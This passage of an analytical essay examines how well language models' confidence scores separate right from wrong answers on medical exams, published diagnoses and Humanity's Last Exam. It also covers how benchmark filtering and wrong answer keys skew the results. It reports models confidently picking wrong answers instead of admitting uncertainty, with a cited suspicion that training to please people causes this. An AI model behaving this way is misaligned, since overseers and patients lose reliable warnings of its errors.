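- The third correction weighted each question by how much it resembled MedQA, on the theory that confidence is more trustworthy on familiar-looking material. It gave 0.503. The weights could tell the two tests apart, but not which MedXpertQA questions the model would get right.
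- A blend of the rank and resemblance methods gave 0.507.

All four rework the old score or add information about what the question looks like, but none adds evidence about whether the answer is right. When She and colleagues searched for the best threshold on MedXpertQA, every version of the score led to a policy of looking up every question.

### How MedXpertQA got so hard

MedQA and MedXpertQA differ in much more than how specialised their questions are. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) built MedXpertQA from 26,675 text questions, drawn from two US licensing exams, 17 specialty board exams and other sources. They had records of how examinees had answered most of these, and kept the ones that people found hardest, leaving 5,013.

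Next, Zuo and colleagues gave the questions to AI models and removed any that a model answered correctly on every attempt, which left 2,612. Choosing questions because models fail them can itself make models look overconfident. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller relative of the model that She and colleagues tested. After removing near-duplicates, Zuo and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude reword the questions and add wrong options so that each question had ten options in total. Licensed physicians then reviewed everything, and 2,455 text questions remained.

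The reviewers found inapplicable options in 399 questions and corrected most of the errors they flagged, but some weak options seem to remain. One example question in the paper asks which of a patient's current drugs is causing a problem, and four of the ten options are drugs the patient isn't taking. Someone who rules those out has a one in six chance of guessing correctly.

Some MedXpertQA questions come from the same licensing exam as MedQA questions, but MedXpertQA questions are harder, have more options, and were filtered using AI models. Any of these differences could cause a fall in AUROC between the two tests.

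Senior medical students and trainees averaged 42.6% on the text questions. Zuo and colleagues tested no language model smaller than Qwen2.5-32B because it scored 15.1%, close to guessing. Newer models do much better. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 25 to 26 points higher than GPT-4o, which had scored 30.4% in the original paper.

### What a model that mostly guesses could know

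Because the model's accuracy was only 14.8% on ten-option questions, nearly all of its right answers may be lucky guesses. If so, no confidence score could pick them out, and an AUROC near 0.5 is weak evidence about the model's self-knowledge.

Suppose the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the ten options. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/10, so an accuracy of 14.8% gives *k* = 5.3%. Of the 74 right answers in 500, then, the model knew about 27 (36%), and the other 47 were lucky guesses.

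If the model were certain of every known answer and equally unsure of every guess, a known answer would always rank above a wrong one. A lucky guess would always tie with a wrong answer and count as half, so the AUROC would be 0.36 + 0.64/2, or 0.68.

This explains part of the result. The highest AUROC that Qwen2.5-32B could reach on MedXpertQA was about 0.68, compared with 0.94 on MedQA under the same assumption. But the AUROC of its margin was nearly two-thirds of the way from chance to that maximum on MedQA, and only 3% of the way on MedXpertQA. Given sampling error, the true AUROC on MedXpertQA could be as high as about 0.58, which is still less than halfway.

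The objection is stronger for MedXpertQA's image questions, which have five options. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained the small medical model MedGemma-4B to state its confidence more accurately. On these questions its calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.184, but its AUROC rose only from 0.486 to 0.514. At 23.4% accuracy, the ceiling for AUROC is about 0.59, so it had very little room to improve.

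She and colleagues also tested five much stronger models, for which the objection is weak. Each answered 200 questions from each test and stated its confidence. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 57.5% on MedXpertQA. By the same calculation, it answered 53% of the questions correctly without guessing. That is 92% of its right answers, so the highest AUROC it could have reached was 0.96. Its actual AUROC was 0.614.

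| Model | Accuracy on MedXpertQA | Know-or-guess ceiling | AUROC on MedXpertQA | AUROC on MMLU-Pro | AUROC on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (margin, 500 questions) | 14.8% | 0.68 | 0.506 | 0.891 | 0.781 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 57.5% | 0.96 | 0.614 | 0.649 | 0.869 |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.0% | 0.93 | 0.538 | 0.627 | 0.842 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.0% | 0.92 | 0.408 | 0.485 | 0.542 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 31.0% | 0.88 | 0.532 | 0.674 | 0.815 |
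| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.5% | 0.87 | 0.493 | 0.529 | 0.461 |

Real models often narrow ten options to two or three, rather than simply knowing the answer or guessing. This can lower the ceiling, because even ideal confidence scores couldn't show which of those narrowed-down picks will be right. Suppose Qwen3.7-Plus had a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 25% chance on the other half, which also averages 57.5%. Confidence that matched those chances exactly would give an AUROC of 0.83. The ceiling can also be higher than the table shows. If plausible wrong options pull a model's accuracy below 10% on the questions it doesn't know, fewer of its right answers are luck. In either case, 0.614 is well below the ceiling. Guessing can't explain a gap that large, and sampling error on 200 questions is only about 0.08 in each direction.

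An AUROC of 0.614 gives an overseer little help. At 57.5% accuracy, 425 of 1,000 answers would be wrong. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, sending the 200 lowest-scored answers to an expert would catch about 113 of the errors, compared with 85 for 200 answers picked at random.

### Poor ranking on easy questions

Results from two of the five models cast doubt on the idea that specialist material makes stated confidence less informative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 96% of the MedQA questions right and Kimi-K2.6 got 91%, but their AUROCs were 0.542 and 0.461 on MedQA, and 0.485 and 0.529 on MMLU-Pro. Their stated confidence seems to have been uninformative on both tests, so it had little room to get worse on MedXpertQA.

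These numbers are imprecise because a model with 96% accuracy makes only eight errors in 200 questions. With so few errors, an AUROC of 0.542 is compatible with a true value above 0.7. Kimi's MedQA result, based on 18 errors, makes a strong signal less likely, and both models also scored near 0.5 on MMLU-Pro.

The other three newer models show a different pattern that also fits the hypothesis badly. The AUROC of Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 0.869 on MedQA to 0.649 on MMLU-Pro, though its accuracy fell by only one point. On MedXpertQA its AUROC was only 0.035 lower than on MMLU-Pro, while its accuracy was 36 points lower. GLM-5.1 also lost most of its ranking ability before the specialist questions, and MiniMax-M2.5 lost about half. Qwen2.5-32B had done best on MMLU-Pro, but She and colleagues measured its confidence by the margin instead of asking it to rate itself, so the difference could come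 from the models or from the method.

A five-point scale may be part of the problem. If a model answers 5 out of 5 nearly every time, its AUROC is close to 0.5, even if it could have expressed differences in confidence on a finer scale. She and colleagues don't report how often each rating occurred.

Accuracy doesn't explain which models rank well on AUROC. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions and found no clear difference in accuracy between Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both in the leading group. In the tests by She and colleagues, one of these two models had the best AUROC on MedQA and the other had the second worst.

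Medical exam questions allow better ranking than this. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) gave 1,273 questions to six decision models, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.784 to 0.901.

The same pattern appears in rheumatology. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) used 172 rheumatology questions from the Spanish entrance exam for specialist training. The decision model Jev, which had been the most cautious in Demir's legal test, answered 93.0% correctly in Spanish and 91.9% in English. Its expected calibration error was 0.030 in Spanish and 0.010 in English, and its AUROC was about 0.91 in both.

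Those scores would be useful to a clinic with no rheumatologist. In Spanish, 42 of Jev's 172 answers had a probability below 0.90, and those 42 contained 10 of its 12 errors. If the clinic sent them to a specialist, two errors would remain in the other 130 answers. The clinic could also use GPT-6 Sol instead, which got 171 of the 172 right.

The rheumatology questions were easy for these models, so the results don't show how well confidence scores work on hard questions. But they count against the broad form of the hypothesis, since the scores worked in a field that lay people cannot judge.

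### Eleven specialties compared

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared medical specialties, so the question format varies less. They used 1,810 four-option questions. Six common specialties, including cardiology and paediatrics, had 145 questions each. The other 940 covered five less common fields: biomedical engineering, clinical laboratory science, clinical psychology, occupational therapy and speech-language pathology.

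The study tested ten open models and three GPT models. GPT-4.1 was the most capable of the three. The main confidence measure was semantic entropy. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a new order each time, and the more its answers varied, the lower its confidence was rated.

| Specialty | Accuracy of GPT-4.1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 89.5% | 0.90 |
| Paediatrics | 89.9% | 0.84 |
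| Infectious diseases | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Neurology | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 89.9% | 0.75 |
| Gastroenterology | 90.1% | 0.75 |
| Clinical psychology | 93.9% | 0.95 |
| Occupational therapy | 89.4% | 0.88 |
| Biomedical engineering | 88.5% | 0.81 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93.2% | 0.71 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31.2% | 0.50 |

AUROC varies widely even among fields where accuracy is almost the same. GPT-4.1 was about 90% accurate in both cardiology and gastroenterology, but its AUROC was 0.90 in one and 0.75 in the other. A hospital that relied on the overall average would misjudge how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in at least one of these departments.

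Some of the spread must be noise, because each specialty contributes few errors. With 145 questions and 90% accuracy, a common specialty contributes about 15, and clinical psychology contributes six or seven. The order also changes with the model. Clinical laboratory science was the second-worst field for ranking with GPT-4.1 but the third-best with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Clinical psychology came first for all three GPT models, so specialty may have some effect that holds across models.

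GPT-4.1's AUROC was no lower in the less common specialties as a group. It averaged 0.84 over four of the five less common specialties, compared with 0.79 over the six common ones.

The exception is speech-language pathology, where ranking was no better than chance. The hypothesis predicts this for an obscure specialty, but a faulty answer key is a more likely cause than missing knowledge, because strong and weak models did about equally badly. All 13 models, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, scored between 27% and 35% there, while 12 of them scored at least 70% in each of the other less common fields. A faulty key would also push AUROC towards 0.5. Testoni and Calixto note only that the dataset's creators saw the same low scores.

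### When calibration and ranking part ways

Testoni and Calixto also found that a model can rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best AUROC in the main results but some of the worst calibration. When the researchers repeated the test with more random sampling, it had an accuracy of 42.2%, an AUROC of 0.868 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.101. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a medically trained model, had an accuracy of 66.6% and the lowest ECE of the ten models, 0.030, but an AUROC of only 0.781. An institution sorting a queue of answers would get a better ranking from Llama-3.2-3B, but also many more errors.

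Calibration can also depend on how randomly a model samples its output, a setting most users never see. DeepSeek-R1-70B was among the best-calibrated models in the main results. With more random sampling, its ECE was 0.119, the worst of the ten models, although its AUROC was the highest.

The calibration figures for the GPT models are less trustworthy. Testoni and Calixto report the average of ECE and the Brier score, which they give as 0.016 for GPT-4.1 in speech-language pathology. Under the usual definitions, the average could not be that low, because the model's accuracy was 31% and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

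Training on medical text doesn't reliably improve calibration or ranking. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, another medical model, was the most accurate of the ten open models on questions about procedures and operations, answering 71.5% correctly. But it had the worst calibration and ranking on those questions among the models that Testoni and Calixto compared in detail.

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests a medical model against the general model of the same family and size. On eight years of the Spanish specialty-entry exam, MedGemma-27B was less confident than Gemma-3-27B and 2.3 points less accurate, and its ECE was lower by 0.026. Their AUROCs differed by 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The exam penalises wrong answers, so a candidate can gain by leaving doubtful questions blank, but none of the four models tested ranked its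 answers by confidence well enough to raise its score this way.

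## Medicine: difficult diagnoses and questions with no right answer

Nearly all the exam questions so far had a right answer among their options, but questions that arise in a clinic may not. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested two models on difficult diagnoses from published case reports and on exam questions, a fifth of which had no correct medical option.

The two models were GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model that stated a probability for each option, and Jev, the decision model from the legal and rheumatology tests. Confidence here means the model's probability for the option it chose. Each model answered every question once in late September 2026, and the table shows GPT-6 Sol at its default "medium" reasoning setting.

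| Test | Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (1,373 exam questions) | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.146 | 0.801 |
| | Jev | 74.8% | 81.1% | 0.063 | 0.845 |
| DiagnosisArena (915 published cases) | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 90.8% | 0.084 | 0.768 |
| | Jev | 59.8% | 69.9% | 0.105 | 0.645 |
| PubMedQA (500 research abstracts) | GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | 92.3% | 0.141 | 0.732 |
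| | Jev | 78.4% | 92.0% | 0.141 | 0.766 |
| New England Journal cases (34) | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 94.4% | | |
| | Jev | 61.8% | 67.6% | | |

In PubMedQA, the model reads a study's abstract without its conclusions and answers a question with yes, no or maybe. In the New England Journal of Medicine's Case Challenges, the model must diagnose a real hospital case, but 34 cases are too few to measure calibration.

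### Useful warnings on hard diagnoses

GPT-6 Sol was about as accurate on the published diagnoses as on the exam questions, so accuracy can't explain the difference in calibration. The hypothesis predicts worse confidence scores on the diagnoses, which few people could check. But GPT-6 Sol's ECE was better on the diagnoses (0.084 against 0.146), and its AUROC was only slightly worse (0.768 against 0.801).

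By these figures, a clinic that sent every answer with confidence below 90% to a specialist would send about 264 of the 915 diagnoses, including about 103 of the 161 wrong ones. On the exam questions, it would send only about 93 of the 1,373 answers, including 57 of the 237 wrong ones. The other 180 wrong answers had confidence of at least 90%, so nobody would review them.

Jev's results fit the hypothesis better. On the diagnoses, Jev gave 17% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, and about a quarter of those were wrong. Its ECE was close enough to GPT-6 Sol's that the difference could be chance, so a buyer who compared only ECE would have missed the problem. But medicine can't be the whole cause, because Jev was well calibrated on the rheumatology exam questions. Its calibration there was about as good as in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), which reports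 a median ECE of 0.028 across 22 datasets, including film reviews and multilingual reading tests.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) started *DiagnosisArena* with 4,175 case reports from ten leading journals. They removed every case that any of three AI models diagnosed correctly in either of two attempts, and every case with too few clues to support a diagnosis. Physicians then removed cases with missing information or an ambiguous diagnosis. The remaining 1,113 cases, of which 915 are public, are hard but answerable.

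The multiple-choice version also makes the task much easier. Zhu and colleagues took the wrong options mainly from partly correct diagnoses that the models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had proposed. o1 was right 61.9% of the time when choosing from four options, but only 31.1% when it had to write its own diagnosis. A clinic that types in a patient's symptoms has no list of options to give the model, so GPT-6 Sol's good result doesn't show how reliable its confidence would be there.

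### An organ that doesn't exist

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a test made up mostly of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". An ordinary medical option is correct for 1,096 questions, and "None of the above" is correct for 115. The other 162 are unanswerable because they are malformed (some refer to missing images) or concern an organ that doesn't exist. There are 100 questions about this organ.

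GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the ordinary questions right and chose "None of the above" for 73.9% of the questions where that was the right answer. But it chose "I don't know" for only 14 of the 162 unanswerable questions, or 8.6%. When asked about the fictional organ, it picked a medical answer 63 times, "None of the above" 28 times and "I don't know" 9 times.

The answer key is a little too strict, because "None of the above" is a reasonable reply to a question about a nonexistent organ, and an overseer would take it as a warning. If either that reply or the keyed answer counts as a warning, GPT-6 Sol gave one on 27% of the unanswerable questions and Jev on 36%. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol gave one on 43%. In the single run of each setting, reasoning made GPT-6 Sol more accurate on the whole test but more likely to choose a medical answer when none was correct.

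These questions also affect how to read the comparison with the diagnoses. Of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors on MetaMedQA, 178 were on the 277 questions with no correct medical option. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho don't report confidence separately for these and the ordinary questions, but the overall average of 97.3% limits what each average could be. Confidence on the ordinary questions must have averaged between about 96.6% and 100%, two to five points above accuracy. On the 277 with no correct medical option, it must have averaged at least 86%, although the model got only 36% of them right.

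On the diagnoses, GPT-6 Sol's average confidence was eight points above its accuracy. So when a right answer was on the list, it was more overconfident on the diagnoses than on the exam questions, as the hypothesis predicts. But the diagnoses were also harder for it (82% right against 95%), and the hard–easy effect also predicts more overconfidence on harder questions. The diagnoses had the lower ECE only because the exam set contained so many defective questions, which harmed calibration far more than difficulty did.

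PubMedQA shows a milder version of this. Experts labelled 55 of the 500 abstracts "maybe" because the evidence in them is inconclusive, and GPT-6 Sol chose "maybe" for only 14 of those. The other 41 account for over a third of its errors on the test.

Nobody had told either model that some MetaMedQA questions might be unanswerable, and such a warning seems to matter a great deal. In the original tests by Griot and colleagues, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with the standard prompt, and for 44% to 52% with prompts that included one.

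*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports another test on the same 1,373 questions, in which models were also asked whether they needed more information. GPT-5.5 recognised 56.2% of the unanswerable questions, and its ECE was 0.062, less than half of GPT-6 Sol's. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that got only 56.4% of the whole test right, recognised 25.9% of them. The two studies used different models, so the extra question may not explain the whole improvement. But greater medical knowledge is unlikely to explain why GPT-4.1-nano recognised more unanswerable questions than GPT-6 Sol.

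### Better calibrated, but no more answers to accept

On MetaMedQA, Jev's confidence had a better ECE (0.063) and AUROC (0.845) than GPT-6 Sol's. Jev assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to only 48 of its 346 wrong answers. Even so, an overseer could not accept more of Jev's answers than GPT-6 Sol's without checking them.

If the overseer accepts each model's most confident 53% of answers, 93.4% of Jev's accepted answers are right, compared with 94.2% of GPT-6 Sol's. Across all possible cut-offs, GPT-6 Sol did slightly but reliably better. Jev was better at ranking its own answers, but not by enough to make up for its 109 additional errors.

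To get this result from GPT-6 Sol, though, the overseer has to find the right cut-off, which is well above 0.9 because the model gave 93% of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or more. As in the legal test, this requires questions with known answers. A clinic without them might accept every answer at 0.9 or above. It would then accept 1,280 of GPT-6 Sol's answers, of which 14% are wrong, or 726 of Jev's, of which 7% are wrong. Jev's calibration is therefore useful to an overseer who must take the confidence figures at face value, but much less useful to one who can test them first.

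### When the model beats the people judging it

The New England Journal lets its readers vote on each case before it publishes the diagnosis. In the 33 cases with a finished poll, readers cast a total of 273,362 votes, choosing from six options in each case. On average, 31.2% of the votes in a case were for the correct diagnosis, compared with the 16.7% expected from random guessing. The most popular option was correct in 16 cases, while GPT-6 Sol was correct in 27 and Jev in 21.

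Readers choose whether to vote, and nobody knows how many are doctors. They could see the scans and photographs, while the models got only the captions. But most of the final diagnoses were online before OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol, so it may have remembered some. Even if memory explains part of the gap, a typical reader who disagrees with GPT-6 Sol about one of these cases has little reason to trust their own view.

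This makes it harder to act on a warning. Of the published diagnoses that GPT-6 Sol gave with less than 90% confidence, about 61% were still right. A reviewer who is right less often than that on these cases would make the results worse by overruling the model. The readers' scores suggest that the clinic needs to send doubtful cases to somebody who is good at that kind of case, not just to any human.

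### Taking the right answer away

MetaMedQA has only 115 questions where "None of the above" is correct. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, ran a larger version of that test. They compared 23 models on 15 medical datasets. On four of these, with 2,382 questions, they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", as Demir did with legal holdings. All the models had to answer immediately, without reasoning.

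Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. Jev's newer version dropped from 77.7% to 66.3%, the general model Gemma4-31B from 82.3% to 65.9%, and Baichuan-M3, a large medical model, from 72.1% to 51.1%. Ignorance of medicine explains only part of this. Jev and Gemma each chose "none of the above" on only about 70% of the questions they had answered correctly in the original form. On the rest, they chose a wrong answer once the right one was removed.

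Du and colleagues also left the questions intact and added an option to abstain, using six datasets with 2,501 questions. Jev abstained on about 4.5% of the questions, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose by half a point at most. Kev-4B, a small open decision model, gained four points but abstained on nearly a quarter of the questions.

The wording of the option to abstain also matters. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from questions in three medical tests and gave the questions to 17 models. The hardest test used specialist cases from the journal *JAMA* and its sister journals, with three wrong options and one option to abstain. GPT-5.2 chose to abstain about half the time when that option read "None of the above", 25% of the time when it read "I don't know", which is no better than picking at random, and 20% of the time when it read "I need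 assistance".

Guo and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to admitting uncertainty, which they suspect comes from training models to please people. A simpler explanation for part of it is that "I don't know" poorly describes the position of a model that has ruled out all three diagnoses. But that doesn't explain the three-quarters of cases in which GPT-5.2 chose a wrong diagnosis instead. On average, the models also abstained less often on the *JAMA* cases than on the two exam-based tests, which fits the hypothesis.

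### Missing and conflicting information

Most of these experiments recorded only whether the model abstained. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) also asked models for their confidence. They tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, replacing the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

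GPT-5 chose the new option for only 19.2% of the questions, about half as often as the older GPT-4o (38.2%). But GPT-5's average confidence was 0.69, down from 0.81 on the intact questions, while GPT-4o's was still 0.86. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 18.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 42.8%. An overseer who looked only at abstentions would have preferred GPT-4o, although GPT-5's confidence scores gave more warning of its errors. (The rates of abstention may be unfairly low for every model, since removing an option takes no information away from the patient's case.)

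The same team added notes to the intact questions, saying for example that some clinical details might be incomplete. With the strongest note, GPT-5's confidence fell only from 0.81 to 0.80. Lower confidence would have made its calibration worse, because the notes didn't change the questions themselves and GPT-5 still got 82% to 84% of them right. Tahermazandarani and colleagues nevertheless count the small drop as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

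A better test changes the case itself. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short cases of an older patient whose memory problems were caused by either probable Alzheimer-type disease or depression. Some cases left out useful facts, such as a relative's account or test results, and others included signs of both conditions. Nazzal gave GPT-4.1-nano each case in three wordings, for 135 trials in total.

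The model's confidence fell by about five points when facts were missing but didn't fall measurably when facts conflicted. The worst result came from cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type disease and some signs of depression, where the model was right in four of nine trials with an average confidence of 73%. Those nine trials cover only three cases, each worded three ways, so this result is tentative and needs follow-up. Over the 108 trials that had a correct answer, the model's confidence was too low on average, but it separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.88.

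### Hard questions and defective ones

GPT-6 Sol's confidence was a fairly good guide to hard diagnoses but a bad one to questions with no right answer. This is probably because its confidence reflects how much better one option looks than the others, while an overseer needs to know whether that option is right. On a hard question, the right answer and some wrong ones all look plausible, so the model divides its probability among them and its confidence drops. On a question with no right answer, one wrong option may look much better than the rest. If the model also gives little weight to "I don't know", nearly all the probability goes to that option, because the total must be 100%.

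*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) may describe a related effect. On true-or-false questions whose exact probabilities were known in advance, Jev's answers made more sense on the assumption that it suppresses a third value besides true and false. Correcting for this raised its median score from 0.771 to 0.978. These weren't medical questions, however, and Jev rarely chose "I don't know" on MetaMedQA even though it was an option.

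Judging each option separately, rather than against the others, lets a model reject them all. Du and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about each option, and at a cut-off of 0.9 the accuracy of Jev's accepted answers rose from about 80% to between 90% and 97%, though it accepted far fewer. But they rescaled the results to add up to 100%, which hides low scores across all the options, a sign that the question is defective. Four options at 2% each become 25% each, and a single option at 8% with the rest near zero looks almost certain.

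An overseer can also ask the model directly whether the information given is enough to answer the question. Nazzal asked this in the prompt, and GPT-4.1-nano replied that it needed more information in all 27 trials where the evidence was evenly balanced or incomplete by design. It also had to choose a diagnosis in those trials, and its average confidence in that choice was still between 64% and 71%.

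## Advanced science: Humanity's Last Exam and the effect of difficulty

When Humanity's Last Exam appeared in early 2025, leading models answered fewer than one in ten of its questions correctly, but they were very confident in most of their answers. The exam was designed around questions that AI could not answer, so this overconfidence may have more to do with difficulty than with science.

### How the makers chose the questions

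The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, gathered questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, most of them academics, and offered $500,000 in prizes. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes how they first tested every question on several leading models. A question with an exact answer advanced only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to revise the question, for example by changing the number of options.

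More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees and then the organisers narrowed these to a public set of 2,500 and a private set. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and physics, chemistry, biology and medicine together make up 27%. One ecology question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Few overseers could check the answer, and the organisers removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web.

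### What the calibration error measures

Each model gives an answer and a stated confidence from 0% to 100%, and another model, o3-mini, marks the answer against the key. The organisers then find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, but the organisers use root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight. If two equal groups have gaps of 10 and 70 points, the ECE is 40 points and the root-mean-square error is 50. Readers therefore can't compare the exam's errors directly with the ECEs from law and medicine, because ECE is usually lower than root-mean-square error for the same answers.

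If a model gave 100% confidence to every answer, its calibration error would be about 100 minus its accuracy. The last column of the table shows that figure for each model, for comparison. The first four rows come from the paper on the exam. The next three come from an encyclopaedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which took them from the leaderboard on 1 May 2026. The last two come directly from the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, in late 2026.

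| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Runner-up, late 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Leader, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

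The leaderboard gives no calibration error for its newest entry, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, which scored 46.1%.

From GPT-4o to the late-2026 leader, calibration error fell by 50 points and accuracy rose by 52. That gain in accuracy alone would have lowered the error of a model that was always certain by just as much. The leader's error is only six points lower than it would be if the model were always certain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's is only three points lower.

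The runner-up's average confidence was at most about 67%, compared with a possible 94% for the leader, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the calibration error. The runner-up must therefore have expressed a good deal of doubt, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether that doubt was about its right answers or its wrong ones.

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34, far better than o1's 83. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* Average confidence was 93% for o1 and 55% for o3. (The gap between o1's average confidence and its accuracy is therefore 85 points, so the published error of 83 must be slightly too low.) When Han and colleagues replaced o3's confidence in each answer with a random number between 0 and 100, the error was 36, hardly worse than the original 34. The accuracy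 of o3 also did not clearly rise with its confidence. Its calibration error was lower than o1's because it gave lower confidence in general, which would not help an institution decide which answers to review.

A model that gets half the questions right and assigns its confidence at random would have an error of about 29, or a few points less if Han and colleagues' method gives lower figures here too. The runner-up's error of 20 is lower than that, but the leader's 39 is higher. Even an error of 20 is weak evidence that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model that gave 47% confidence to every answer would have an error close to zero.

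### Keeping only the questions that models missed

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, all at 80% confidence, and gets 800 right. Someone building a hard exam keeps only the 200 it missed. On that exam the model's accuracy is zero and its confidence is still 80%, so it looks 80 percentage points overconfident, even though its confidence matched its accuracy on the full set of questions.

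Humanity's Last Exam did something close to this to the models used to filter its questions. The medical tests MedXpertQA and DiagnosisArena also removed questions that models could answer. Humanity's Last Exam acknowledges that low accuracy is partly by design, but argues that models with such low accuracy should recognise their uncertainty. That is fair if a model can tell that a question is unusually hard, but in the example nothing distinguished the 200 questions from the other 800 until somebody marked the answers.

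The filtering did not use later models. If a new model also had an 80% chance of getting each of the 1,000 questions right, stated 80% confidence, and made mistakes that were independent of the old model's, it would get 160 of the 200 questions left after filtering right and look perfectly calibrated. In practice, models share many mistakes, so the new model might get only 100 right and look 30 points overconfident. This distortion shrinks as the overlap in mistakes shrinks, so it should be smaller for a model that now gets half the exam right than for GPT-4o.

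Some distortion probably remains, because the filter favours questions that look easier than they are. The old models would have missed a question with an obvious but wrong answer, and the new ones may miss it too.

Selection can't explain why models of equal accuracy differ so much in calibration. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard from August 2025, five models had accuracy between 17.8% and 20.3% but calibration errors of 34, 39, 57, 70 and 71. In late 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the runner-up were level on accuracy, with errors of 51 and 20. These models answered the same questions in the same format and were graded against the same key, so the remaining explanation is how their developers built and trained them.

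### When the answer key is wrong

In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that around 30% of the exam's official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's team partly replicated the finding, according to another version of the encyclopaedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*.

The filter helps explain how so many errors could get in. When a model correctly answers a question that has a wrong answer key, the filter marks the answer wrong and lets the question through. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and nearly all of those passed, they would account for about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers, or 27%. The reviewers would then have to catch them in fields where few people are qualified to do so.

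Errors in the answer key had little effect on the early results. If 30% of the key is wrong, a model that is truly right on 10% of the questions loses about three points of accuracy, because it would have missed most of the wrongly keyed questions anyway. A model that is right on 80% loses 24 points, all of which look like overconfidence. So as models improve, how the questions were selected matters less and errors in the key matter more.

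The answer-key errors FutureHouse found are too few to account for the exam's calibration errors. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the questions, so a 30% error rate in those subjects affects about 5% of the exam. Answer-key errors could explain a calibration error of 39 or 51 only if they were far more common in mathematics and physics.

An answer key can be less reliable than the model it is used to grade. Suppose a model solves 49 of 50 physics problems correctly, but the experts who wrote the key made mistakes on five of those 49. The key is then 90% right and the model 98%, but the model scores only 88%. An overseer would have good reason to trust the experts when the key and the model disagree, but would be wrong on five of those six problems.

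The exam's makers now publish HLE-Rolling, an edition they keep correcting. Scale Labs reports that for the September 2026 version they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If "easy" means easy for current models, they have applied the filter again, this time with newer models.

### The same question made harder

Han and colleagues also gave the OpenAI models simple school mathematics problems, and all four got 96% to 97% right. On Humanity's Last Exam, o1's accuracy was 88 points lower than on these problems, but its average confidence was only seven points lower. For o3, accuracy was 76 points lower and confidence 29 points lower. But o3 was underconfident on the easy problems, with an average confidence of 84%. Asking o3 to explain its confidence raised its average confidence to 90%, although it gave no explanation.

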